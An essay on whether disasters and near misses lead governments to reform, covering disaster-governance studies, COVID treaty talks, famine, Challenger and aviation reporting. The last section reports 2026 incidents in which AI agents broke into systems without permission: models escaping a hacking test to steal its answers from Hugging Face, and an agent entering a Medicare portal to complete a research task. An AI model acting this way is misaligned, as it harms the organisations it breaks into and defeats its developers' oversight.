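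The timing is also a problem, because the disasters happened in the same years as the first set of scores. If an earthquake struck in 2008 and the government passed new building rules in 2009, the reform may already have raised the government's starting score, and the test would show little or no change. The study is therefore better at detecting slow reforms than the quick ones that Kingdon's policy windows would produce.

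### A second study finds some links

*Drivers of Change in National Disaster Governance* (Wanner 2020, *Politics and Governance*) used the same self-awarded scores but compared each report with the one before. It classed each change as negative, negligible or positive, and took account of more features of each country, including how effective its government was and how freely its citizens could criticise and replace it.

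| | Nohrstedt and colleagues | Wanner |
|---|---|---|
| Countries in the main test | 85 | 64 |
| More deaths than usual | No clear link | Less improvement |
| More economic damage than usual | No clear link | More improvement |
| Large share of the population affected | Not tested in this form | More improvement, especially where citizens have more political voice |

The link with economic damage is weak. It is significant only at the 10% level and disappears in a simpler version of the analysis. The link with the share of the population affected is stronger and appears in both versions. Wanner also found that an effective government made improvement more likely, but this effect shrank as disasters became more frequent, perhaps because officials were too busy responding to the previous disaster.

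Some of these links could easily be due to chance, since the study has about 18 explanatory factors and only 112 observations. Wanner also warns that each reporting period lasted several years, so an improvement may have come before the disaster it seems to follow. The study probably doesn't refute Nohrstedt and colleagues, who tested a simpler claim. The two results are compatible if disasters have little effect on average but a larger one where they hurt many people who can vote.

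Neither study supports the idea that worse disasters reliably bring more reform. The finding about deaths suggests the opposite, and a more recent paper offers an explanation.

### When a disaster is too severe

Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Defocusing disasters?*, ask whether climate disasters lead governments to pass laws that reduce greenhouse gas emissions. In their model, a disaster frightens voters, who then want more protection from future disasters. It also destroys output and forces the government to rebuild, which leaves less money for anything else. A government that wants to be re-elected balances the two. In the simplest version of the model, a disaster increases reform only if

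(weight on the future) × (how much the policy reduces risk) × (extra fear of another disaster) > (how much more money matters when people are poorer) × (output destroyed).

Suppose the left side is 6, and the factor for money on the right is 0.2. A disaster that destroys 10 units of output makes the right side 2, so reform increases. If it destroys 30 units, the two sides are equal. If it destroys 50, the right side is 10 and the government does less than it would have without a disaster, even though voters are more worried. Moderate disasters therefore help reform and the worst ones hinder it. Most work on focusing events would lead us to expect the opposite. The lost output can also hold back reform for years after the fear has faded, because a country that has lost roads and factories stays poorer for some time.

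This result assumes that a catastrophe frightens people no more than a moderate flood, since the left side of the inequality does not include the size of the disaster. If fear grew in proportion to the damage, both sides would rise together, and severity alone could not turn a disaster that helps reform into one that hinders it. In the more general version of the model, fear counts for more when people expect the next disaster to be worse, so the outcome depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

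The money argument also applies more to some reforms than to others. A sea wall is expensive, but a government can change a building code or a lifeboat rule at little cost to itself. Galanis and colleagues suggest, outside the formal model, that rebuilding also takes up officials' attention. That would affect cheap reforms too, and it fits the earlier point that a crisis in one field can delay reform in another.

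### The storms of 1990

Their evidence comes from a series of windstorms that hit Western Europe within 35 days in early 1990. They selected the four countries where the number of climate-related disasters that year was more than four standard deviations above the national average: Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. They compared these with twelve neighbours.

From 1990 to 2000, the four countries had on average 0.303 fewer climate laws each than the comparison suggests they would otherwise have had. This is a large difference, because the average country had only about 0.30 such laws in that period. The comparison group began passing climate laws in 1990, and the four countries began in 1997. Public concern about global warming rose in every country with survey data, and rose most where the storms had done the most damage relative to the size of the economy. In Luxembourg,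 the storms cost 3% of GDP and the share of people seriously concerned rose by 30%, but it was the only country whose rate of new climate laws did not increase over the next two decades.

Galanis and colleagues call this an illustration of their model, not a definitive test of cause and effect, and there are good reasons for this caution. With only four affected countries, a few laws can change the result. The method also selects countries by how unusual their year was, not by how much they suffered. Finland qualified with two disasters because it hardly ever has any, while Belgium, which had six, went into the comparison group along with Germany and Britain, which the storms hit hard. When the researchers lowered the threshold to three standard deviations, which moved Belgium and several others into the affected group, the estimate changed sign and was no longer significant. They take this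 to mean that only extreme shocks have the effect, but it could also mean that there is no effect.

The count of laws is doubtful too. Finland and the Netherlands introduced carbon taxes in 1990, before almost any other country, and Denmark followed in 1992. The count records no laws in these countries before 1997, so it evidently leaves out some of the most important climate policy of the period. The resource explanation also looks weak, because the four countries' extra storm damage averaged only about 0.12% of GDP a year over the decade.

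The model is still useful because it offers a reason why public alarm and reform can move in opposite directions. Galanis and colleagues also cite other research that is consistent with a gap between alarm and reform. One study found that politicians in European parties did not talk more about the environment after extreme weather, apart from a brief response by Green parties. Another, of 15 American communities, found that local governments changed how they managed the risk of floods and fires but proposed almost nothing to reduce emissions.

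### Whether the reform fits the danger

Counting new laws doesn't distinguish good reforms from bad ones. Thomas Birkland tried to do so in his 2006 book *Lessons of Disaster*. According to a 2007 review with the same title, he counted a change as learning only if policymakers deliberately used new information from a disaster to design a better policy.

Natural disasters in America often fail to bring about the reforms that would reduce future losses. Experts agree that the cheapest way to reduce losses is to act beforehand, for example by enforcing building codes or keeping houses off flood plains. But under a 1988 law, states received federal money for such work only after a disaster, as an extra 10% on top of certain repair grants. After the Midwest floods of 1993, Congress raised this to 15% of federal relief but still paid only afterwards. Birkland records in *Lessons of Disaster* that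 from 1988 to mid-1996 these projects received less than 2% as much money as general relief. He also points out that the best time to make a town safer is during rebuilding, when people are least interested in the next disaster.

In 2000 Congress created a small fund to prepare for disasters. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, already had a programme called Project Impact, which helped local governments and businesses prepare together. When an earthquake shook Seattle in February 2001, supporters credited the programme for the limited damage. The new Bush administration ended it that year, calling it ineffective. The programme was too new for anyone to have firm evidence of whether it worked.

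Congress responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 with a much larger reorganisation, creating the Department of Homeland Security and putting FEMA inside it. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that the reorganisation had little to do with what had gone wrong. The attacks had revealed poor intelligence and weak immigration controls, whereas the emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon had gone fairly well. The CIA and FBI, which were best placed to stop another attack, stayed outside the new department. FEMA went in partly because it was too weak politically to resist.

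The new department took preparedness work away from FEMA, and Congress gave it back in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina. The department also distributed equipment for chemical and biological attacks partly by giving every state a share, so some small cities had plenty of money while New York and Washington had too little. Birkland thinks the changes made the country worse at handling natural disasters. But he acknowledges that FEMA was already declining before September 2001 and that Katrina might have overwhelmed any agency, so the reorganisation cannot be blamed for everything that happened in New Orleans.

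Even a reform well suited to one danger can create another. In 2001 cockpit doors were too flimsy to keep out a determined attacker, so after that year's hijackings regulators required airlines to fit reinforced doors that pilots could keep locked from inside. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner used such a door to lock out the captain and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The doors may well have prevented hijackings, but their designers had focused on the previous disaster, as with the Eastland's lifeboats.

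### Powers that outlast the emergency

Poor fit matters more if governments keep hasty measures that turn out badly, and the economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that they often do. He described a ratchet in which the American government took on new powers in each war or depression and gave up only some of them afterwards. Agencies and interest groups had come to depend on the new arrangements, and the public had grown used to them.

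Congress gave the president broad powers over trade with the enemy in 1917, during the First World War. Franklin Roosevelt used the same law to close the country's banks in March 1933, more than fourteen years after the fighting had stopped. The emergency he declared was still legally in force in 1973, when a Senate committee found that it and three later emergencies gave presidents access to about 470 special powers.

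The ratchet does not explain everything. Rationing and most price controls ended soon after the Second World War, and Congress created Medicare, one of the largest federal programmes, in 1965 without a comparable emergency. Nor is a measure necessarily bad because it has lasted. Employers have deducted income tax from American wages since 1943, when the government needed money for the war, and few people would go back to paying it all at once. Higgs's evidence shows that crisis measures can survive for reasons unrelated to the crisis, so we can learn little from their survival about whether they work.

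Security law after 2001 provides a more direct test, because Congress gave parts of the Patriot Act an expiry date. It renewed them several times and in 2006 made most of them permanent. The National Security Agency used one temporary section to collect records of almost all Americans' telephone calls. In 2014 a federal oversight board reported that it had found no case in which this programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

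The correction came nearly fourteen years after the attacks, and it needed a second shock. The public learned about the programme in 2013 only because Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked secret documents. The law's expiry dates also helped by forcing Congress to vote. But for most of those fourteen years, the legislators who renewed the law could not publicly discuss how the government was using it.

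### What governments did after COVID-19

COVID-19 is the largest recent test of whether disasters lead to reform. It killed at least seven million people by official counts and probably more than twice as many, and every government experienced it. Preparing better was also cheap compared with the damage. In 2022 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that preparedness needed about $10.5 billion a year in extra international funding. The Pandemic Fund, which governments launched that November to help close the gap, started with pledges of about $1.4 billion in total.

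The United States followed a similar course. In 2022 President Biden asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to prepare for pandemics, but Congress did not approve it. In August 2025 the health department cancelled almost $500 million of work on vaccines that use mRNA, the technology behind two of the first successful COVID-19 vaccines.

The more likely explanation for this is that interest faded and the pandemic had become a partisan subject, at least in the United States. A lack of money, as in the model of severe disasters, is less convincing because governments had found more than $10 trillion for relief and recovery.

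Governments did complete one international reform, amending the existing rules on reporting outbreaks in 2024 to add a higher level of alert. The changes took effect in most countries in September 2025. Governments also negotiated a more ambitious new treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. The World Health Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025, but governments could agree to it only by postponing the hardest part, an annex on sharing viruses and the benefits that come from them.

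The dispute is about who pays and who gets the vaccines. Companies need samples and genetic sequences of new viruses to make vaccines and tests. Poorer countries, where many outbreaks begin, do not want to share these and then be last to get vaccines, as they were in 2021. Under the main text, participating manufacturers should make 20% of their pandemic products available to WHO, at least half of that as a donation, but the annex still has to specify how this would work. By July 2026 African governments and the European Union had each proposed a model, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation.

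Governments had meant to finish the annex by May 2026, but on 1 May WHO (2026) announced that they needed more time. The new deadline is May 2027. The treaty cannot take effect without the annex (Ananthan, 2026, *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen-sharing dispute*). Countries can begin signing and ratifying the treaty only once the annex is complete, and the treaty then needs 60 ratifications (Free Malaysia Today, 2026, *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty*). Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chaired an independent review of the pandemic, complained that the process was dragging on.

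In September one of the agreement's architects warned against losing momentum (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). Talks that month ended without consensus, and some delegations told Ramakrishnan that there was no reason to rush (*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). The November round went better, and Brazil's ambassador described considerable progress on both access to viruses and the sharing of benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). But the round ended on 13 November without an agreed text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) repeated the target of May 2027.

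That would be more than seven years after the pandemic began. After the Titanic sank, 13 countries agreed on a safety convention in 21 months, though it never came into force. The pandemic treaty involves far more countries, and their interests are harder to reconcile. It resembles the deadlocks over economic reform, in which everyone wants the problem solved but hopes someone else will bear the burden.

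The reform also does less than Clark's panel recommended in 2021. The panel wanted WHO to be able to send investigators to the site of an outbreak at short notice. Governments did not grant this power, so a country that wants to hide the start of the next pandemic can still keep investigators out.

### Famine and hunger

The economist Amartya Sen's comparison of famine in India and China offers a way to test how much the visibility of a harm matters. Sen argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. India's last great famine killed two to three million people in Bengal in 1943, under British rule. When drought struck the Indian state of Maharashtra in 1972 and 1973, the elected government employed nearly five million people on public projects so that they could afford food, and there was no comparable disaster. China, where nobody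 could publish bad news or vote out the government, had a famine between 1958 and 1961 that killed perhaps 30 million people.

Sen argues that famine seldom hurts rulers, so they need another reason to care about it. Newspapers can photograph the starving, opposition parties can blame the government, and voters can punish it.

Chronic hunger rarely has these effects. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Jean Drèze and Sen estimated that India had about 3.9 million more deaths a year in the 1980s than it would have had at China's death rate. On that estimate, ordinary deprivation in India killed more people every eight years than China's great famine had. Democratic India tolerated this because malnourished children died a few at a time, across the country and throughout the year.

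This supports the view that democracies respond to the form of a harm as well as its size. It also suggests that a free press and elections are a poor defence against a gradual loss of control over AI, which would not produce photographs like those of a famine. Wanner used Sen's argument to explain why improvement was more likely when a disaster affected many people in a country where citizens had a political voice.

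However, famine is also much easier to prevent than chronic hunger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of visibility. Sen estimated that a famine usually threatens less than a tenth of the population and that replacing all the victims' lost income would seldom cost more than 3% of national income. A government can do this in a few months with public works. Ending chronic hunger takes decades of better health care, clean water, sanitation and education. Democracies might therefore neglect chronic hunger even if everyone could see it, because it is hard to end.

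Other critics dispute the claim about famine. The political scientist Olivier Rubin cites Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people starved under elected governments, and Bihar in India in 1966 and 1967. Defenders can reply that the death tolls were small by historical standards or that the democracies were new and weak. These points are reasonable, but if they dismiss every failure as not quite a famine or not quite a democracy, the claim becomes impossible to refute. Dan Banik, who studied starvation in the Indian state of Orissa, found that newspapers there repeatedly reported deaths, but the coverage did not help much because officials could dispute whether hunger had caused them.

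Chronic hunger can also become a political issue without a famine. In 2001 Indian campaigners went to the Supreme Court after reports that people were starving in Rajasthan while government warehouses were full of grain. By contrasting hunger with the full warehouses, they made a slow harm visible. The court ordered state governments to serve cooked lunches in primary schools, and in 2013 Parliament granted up to two-thirds of the population a legal right to subsidised grain. Even so, a 2019–21 national survey found that about 35% of Indian children under five were too short for their age, a sign of long-term malnutrition.

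## Whether surviving a danger makes people and governments less careful

One possible reason a disaster brings little reform is that people who survive it feel safer than they should. Runciman's seven crises cannot show how often this happens, because he picked them to illustrate it. Psychologists, economists and sociologists have looked for the same effect in hurricanes, floods, rocket launches and aviation, where there are many more cases and none were chosen to fit a theory about democracy.

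Much of this research is about near misses, events that could have ended in disaster but, by chance, did not.

### Near misses in the laboratory

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argued that organisations fail to learn from near misses because managers count them as successes. In one experiment, business students, NASA staff and contractors judged a fictional manager who had skipped safety checks on an unmanned spacecraft. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions of the story. In one the mission went smoothly, in another a design flaw caused trouble but the craft survived because the Sun happened to be in the right place, and in the third the mission failed. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission.

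In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked people whether they would take a risk themselves. Everyone saw the same data on how often equipment failed, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to take the risk.

In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011), participants decided how much flood insurance to buy or whether to flee a hurricane. Some of them had previously escaped harm by chance. According to Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*, those participants bought less insurance, in some cases none, and were less willing to evacuate. Specialists in risk and natural disasters reacted the same way as the general public.

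These participants were making a mistake, because the experimenters had told them the odds. If a hurricane has a 30% chance of hitting a town, the chance is 30% whether or not the last one missed. In real life the odds are unknown, so a country that has survived several crises has some reason to feel more confident. People in the experiments had no such reason, but they became more confident anyway.

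The effect depends on how people interpret their escape. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested this with decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in the hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took fewer precautions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first kind of near miss resilient and the second vulnerable. People will probably see a resilient near miss in a storm that leaves their street untouched, and a vulnerable one in a storm that drops a tree on a neighbour's empty car.

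A vulnerable near miss clearly makes people more careful than a resilient one, but it is less clear that it makes them more careful than no near miss at all. In a later hurricane experiment, people who heard about a harmless near miss took fewer precautions than people who heard about none, so visible damage may only restore the caution people would have had without a near miss.

Dillon thinks a near miss changes how bad people expect a disaster to be more than how likely they think it is. If so, officials will achieve little by repeating the odds to people who have just had a lucky escape, and should instead describe what would have happened if the storm had hit. But these experiments all used imaginary dangers, and people may behave differently when their own house is at risk.

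### Storms and fires that really missed

Studies of real near misses are less consistent. In July 1996 people in South Carolina left their homes because of Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that this false alarm had only a minor influence on people's decisions about whether to leave when Hurricane Fran approached two months later.

For *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (2024), De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues interviewed 871 residents of flood-prone parts of Florida in 2019, while forecasters expected Dorian to hit the state. The storm missed, and several months later the researchers questioned 255 of them again. Their average score for worry about flooding had fallen from 2.6 to 2.4, but their estimates of how likely a flood was and how much damage it would do had not changed significantly.

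This only weakly supports the near-miss effect. The first interviews took place during an emergency, so worry would probably have fallen afterwards even if nobody drew any lesson from the escape. To detect complacency, the researchers would have needed to know how worried people were before Dorian formed.

A near miss can also lower people's sense of danger and still prompt them to act. *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* reports that residents saw less risk after the fire than before it, but were more likely to plan precautions. Both responses may have been reasonable, since a fire burns some of the fuel for the next one.

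House prices suggest that near misses sometimes make people more cautious. Bakkensen, Ding and Ma cite a study of Pitt County, North, Carolina, which found that prices fell by about 8% after Hurricane Floyd in 1999. Researchers often look at homes that escaped flooding, so that they don't mistake the cost of repairs for fear of another flood. Buyers who can see ruined houses nearby have good reason to think of the escape as a disaster that almost happened.

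The most recent evidence comes from central China, where freezing rain is common and usually does little harm. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness*, surveyed 533 households in five cities between May 2025 and April 2026. In their statistical model, a household with experience of repeated but mild episodes had a 75% chance of regarding the risk as highly normal and a 12% chance of being well supplied for a power cut. Households that had suffered worse disruption were better prepared.

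That fits the laboratory results, but Cheng and colleagues surveyed each household only once and relied on volunteers. People who see freezing rain as normal may also remember past episodes as milder than they were.

### Flood insurance and levees

Caution can fade even when nobody has had a lucky escape. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) tracked American flood insurance over 18 years and 643 major floods. Homeowners decide each year whether to buy a policy, and a flood does not affect the price. In communities that had flooded, the share of homeowners with insurance rose by up to 9% (from 100 policies to about 109, for example). It then declined steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect any effect.

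A homeowner who used all the available information would hardly react to one more flood, because most communities have decades of records and detailed public flood maps. Gallagher suggests that residents forget past floods, or move away and are replaced by newcomers who don't know about the floods. Insurance coverage returned to its old level faster in growing communities, which suggests that newcomers are part of the explanation. An electorate also changes as younger voters replace those who die, but much more slowly than the population of a fast-growing suburb.

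News coverage also increased insurance. Communities that had not flooded bought more insurance if they received the same local television stations as a community that had. Their increase was about a third as large as the flooded community's, even when their own history of flooding was quite different.

One of Gallagher's results counts against Runciman's idea that confidence builds up with each crisis. When a community flooded more than once, insurance take-up rose and fell in the same way each time. If surviving a flood had made homeowners more confident, fewer of them should have bought insurance after the next one.

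Flood defences can also make people less careful. In the 1940s, the geographer Gilbert White warned that levees, the embankments that hold back a river, encourage people to build on the land behind them. Researchers call this the levee effect. A levee stops the small floods that would remind residents of the danger, and when a large flood gets over it, there is more to destroy.

| | Houses at risk | Chance of a flood each year | Average number flooded per year |
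|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Levee, no new building | 50 | 1% | 0.5 |
| Levee, moderate building | 500 | 1% | 5 |
| Levee, heavy building | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |

The levee reduces the average damage until the town has ten times as many houses, after which the town is worse off than before. Each flood also does far more damage, so the town may find it harder to recover.

After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, Congress approved a large system of flood defences. The planning researcher Raymond Burby found that the Army Corps of Engineers, in justifying the cost, had expected 79% of the benefits to come from new development that the levees would make possible. Much of the land behind the levees flooded during Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

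People who build behind a levee may not be complacent, because the land is safer and federal rules generally do not require flood insurance behind an approved levee. The levee effect is good evidence that protection can increase total losses, but weaker evidence of what residents believe.

### How NASA came to accept a known fault

Experts can come to accept a danger they have noticed and studied. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts, because hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, and engineers had found gas damage to them after several earlier flights. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* describes how NASA waived its requirements for the rings because a second ring had always held. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*,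 engineers also tried repairs, including a heat-resistant putty, which seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance. Her *System Effects* explains that a flight with damaged rings was often followed by flights with little or no damage, so engineers thought they had solved the problem. Some incidents were so unusual that nobody expected them to happen again, while others happened so often that they seemed part of how the shuttle worked. Every safe landing strengthened the belief that the fault was acceptable.

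The shuttle had by then completed 24 flights without a loss, which was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so the clean record gave almost no reason to prefer the managers' figure.

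After Challenger, NASA began to track faults more carefully and hired more safety staff. Budget cuts later reversed much of this, and Vaughan notes that the growing number of successful missions made the cuts seem reasonable. In 2003 Columbia and its crew of seven were lost after a piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle's wing during launch. Foam had been coming loose for years, and engineers had come to accept it, as they had accepted the fault behind the Challenger accident. Even then, many people at NASA told Vaughan that the two accidents had nothing in common.

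Complacency was only part of the problem. NASA still grounded the shuttle whenever engineers found an obvious danger, such as a cracked fuel duct. Congress and the White House expected more flights than they paid for, and senior managers relied on the project engineers to tell them how serious a fault was. Vaughan studied an organisation that had already had a disaster. Others may accept similar faults for decades without an accident, and nobody investigates them.

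### What launch organisations learn from failure

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai avoided that problem by studying successful launches as well as failures. Their paper, *Failing to Learn?* (2010), covers more than 4,600 orbital launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. According to *Making the Most of Failure*, a summary of the study by strategy+business, organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. They also kept an estimated 89% of what they learned from a failure after one year, but only 34% of what they learned from a success. At those rates, after three years they would still have about 70% of what they learned from a failure and 4% of what they learned from a success.

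Madsen and Desai illustrate the difference with two shuttle flights. In October 2002 foam from Atlantis's fuel tank damaged one of its boosters, but the mission succeeded and NASA did little about the foam. A few months later foam destroyed Columbia. NASA stopped all shuttle flights, and investigators recommended 29 changes (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

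The study is good evidence that organisations learn little from success, but it does not show that success makes them careless. If success made organisations careless, failure should have become more likely after a long run of successful launches. The main finding is only that failure did not become much less likely. The results may also overstate how much organisations learn from failure, because those that gave up after a bad failure have no later launches to count.

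### Aviation's reports of near misses

People in aviation try to learn from near misses without waiting for a crash. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, so the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), does not learn who reported what. People who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty.

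The system began after a disaster. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same landing instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

From February 2009 to January 2025, no accident involving an American airline's passenger jet killed more than one person. Reports of near misses probably helped, as did better aircraft, training and cockpit warning systems.

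The period ended on 29 January 2025, when an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Michigan Public (2025) reports that National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigators then found 15,214 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come close there. In 85 of these, about two a month, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

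NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told reporters that the data came from a voluntary reporting system the FAA could have checked at any time, according to FlightGlobal. Congress had added ten daily flights at the airport the year before the crash, apparently without knowing about the near misses, according to Insurance Journal's *Close Calls at National Airport Raised Questions. Why Were No Changes Made?* (2025). The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* adds that the FAA had failed to act on recommendations from local air traffic controllers. The FAA restricted helicopter flights near the airport within weeks of the crash.

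A reporting system can signal that something is wrong, but it cannot make anyone with power pay attention. The NTSB's finding on the probable cause included the failure to review the data regularly. Such a failure differs from complacency as Runciman describes it, in which people know about a danger and expect to survive it. Some FAA officials may have thought this way, but others may never have looked at the figures.

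### From individuals to whole democracies

A lucky escape may affect elected leaders as it affects anyone else. The closest evidence comes from a 2017 study of chief executives by Gennaro Bernile, Vineet Bhagwat and Raghavendra Rau. Executives who had lived through a moderately deadly natural disaster as children ran their companies more aggressively than those who had not, while those who had lived through the deadliest disasters were more cautious. This resembles the difference between resilient and vulnerable near misses, though other things could have shaped the executives in the many years since.

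People in a democracy can interpret the same near miss differently. Dillon points out that researchers still need to study what happens when some members of a group see an escape as proof of safety and others see it as a warning. Opposition parties and journalists have a reason to present a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, while ministers have a reason to say that the system worked. The cautious side sometimes wins. Louisiana officials, for example, began the work that led to the Hurricane Pam exercise after a storm narrowly missed New Orleans.

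Most of Runciman's crises were also not near misses. The Cuban missile crisis was a near miss, but the Depression and the crash of 2008 did enormous damage before countries recovered. Those two are more like floods, after which people become more careful for a while and then forget. Forgetting, like overconfidence, would make a democracy slow to prevent the next crisis, but it would not make each generation more confident than the last.

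Governments also get far less practice than launch organisations. The nine countries that Madsen and Desai studied averaged almost 100 launches a year in total. A country may have one major crisis in a decade, and different people will be in charge by the next one. Written rules can preserve a lesson when staff leave, but later decisions can weaken those rules, as happened at NASA.

Researchers do not seem to have tested the near-miss effect directly on governments or voters. Hurricanes would make a good test, because small changes in the weather decide which places they hit. A researcher could measure how much governments changed their spending on flood defences after a hurricane narrowly missed them, and compare that with the change over the same period in places that no hurricane had threatened. If Runciman is right, democracies should spend less after a near miss, and the effect should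 grow with each one they survive.

The same test could compare democracies with autocracies, but there is very little evidence for that comparison. The Chinese survey shows a similar pattern among households under an authoritarian government, but provides no evidence about that government's officials. The launch data must include many Soviet rockets, but the main results do not separate them from the others.

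In 1983, tests at the Soviet nuclear plant at Ignalina in Lithuania showed that lowering the control rods into a reactor could briefly increase its power instead of reducing it. The designers told other plants with the same type of reactor, but nobody had corrected the fault when one of those reactors exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986. Secrecy probably mattered at least as much as overconfidence, because operators knew little about earlier accidents at other plants. The case suggests that an autocracy can fail to learn from a near miss as completely as NASA did, and Runciman would need a direct comparison to show that democracies are more prone to this failure.

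## What governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI systems belonging to at least four companies broke into computers they had no permission to enter. There are no reports that anyone was hurt, so governments had a series of near misses to learn from. If small failures are enough to start reform, it should have started then. Less than five months passed between the first public report and early December, which is long enough to see what governments proposed and whether it fitted the danger, but too short to see whether any of it will last.

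### How the public found out

On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later OpenAI said the agent was its own. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) identifies two models as responsible, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one. OpenAI had not yet released the second model, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

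OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, taking tens of thousands of automated actions, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report, but its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions two days after the disclosure (Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive asked for the details of the hack and for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*).

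Other companies then made similar disclosures. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

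Australia found out much more slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that the government released in November. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get private data from a government institute, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information.

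OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but OpenAI did not write to Australia until 10 September. It sent the message to an e-mail address meant for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it until the next day. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the message was sent. The news took 92 days to get from the agent to the prime minister's office, and 83 of those days passed before OpenAI wrote. The story was public by 25 September, when The Straits Times published *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026).

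OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by reviewing billions of past test and training runs. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Most of the known failures therefore happened before the public heard of any of them.

### Focusing events and usable warnings

The attack on Hugging Face meets most of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event. It was sudden, it had an identifiable victim, and it showed that worse harm was possible. The public and policymakers learned who was responsible on the same day. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls it the first publicly known case of AI agents planning and carrying out such an attack by themselves. But there were no pictures and nobody was injured, so it resembled Three Mile Island more than the Exxon Valdez. In Platformer's view, few people were ready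 to acknowledge what the attack meant.

The Medicare breach does not meet the condition that everyone learns of the event at once. OpenAI knew about it at least six weeks before the public did, and Australian officials knew about two weeks before. In the released messages, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

Yet the Medicare breach led to more definite plans than the attack on Hugging Face. One reason may be that the victim was a government. Another may be that Australia has no leading AI developer of its own, so it would lose less from strict rules than the United States would. A third possible reason, drawn from the theory of institutional friction, is that an Australian government with a majority in the lower house faces fewer veto points than an American president does. We cannot separate these explanations by comparing only two countries.

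The incidents were fairly good warnings. People with power saw them and could trace them to AI, and every institution that had to respond was intact. Nobody knows whether enough time remains to act. The incidents also resemble loss of control in an important respect, since the agents went beyond what their developers intended and, in Australia, nobody noticed for weeks.

The resemblance is weaker in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI had prompted the models to hack and they were trying to cheat on a test. As far as anyone has reported, they were not trying to gain power or avoid being shut down. The Medicare agent did less damage, but its case may be more informative because the agent had been assigned ordinary research and broke in to complete it.

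### Rules that already existed

Several governments had passed AI laws before the incidents of 2026, which is some evidence that legislatures can act without a disaster. But those laws were poorly suited to the incidents.

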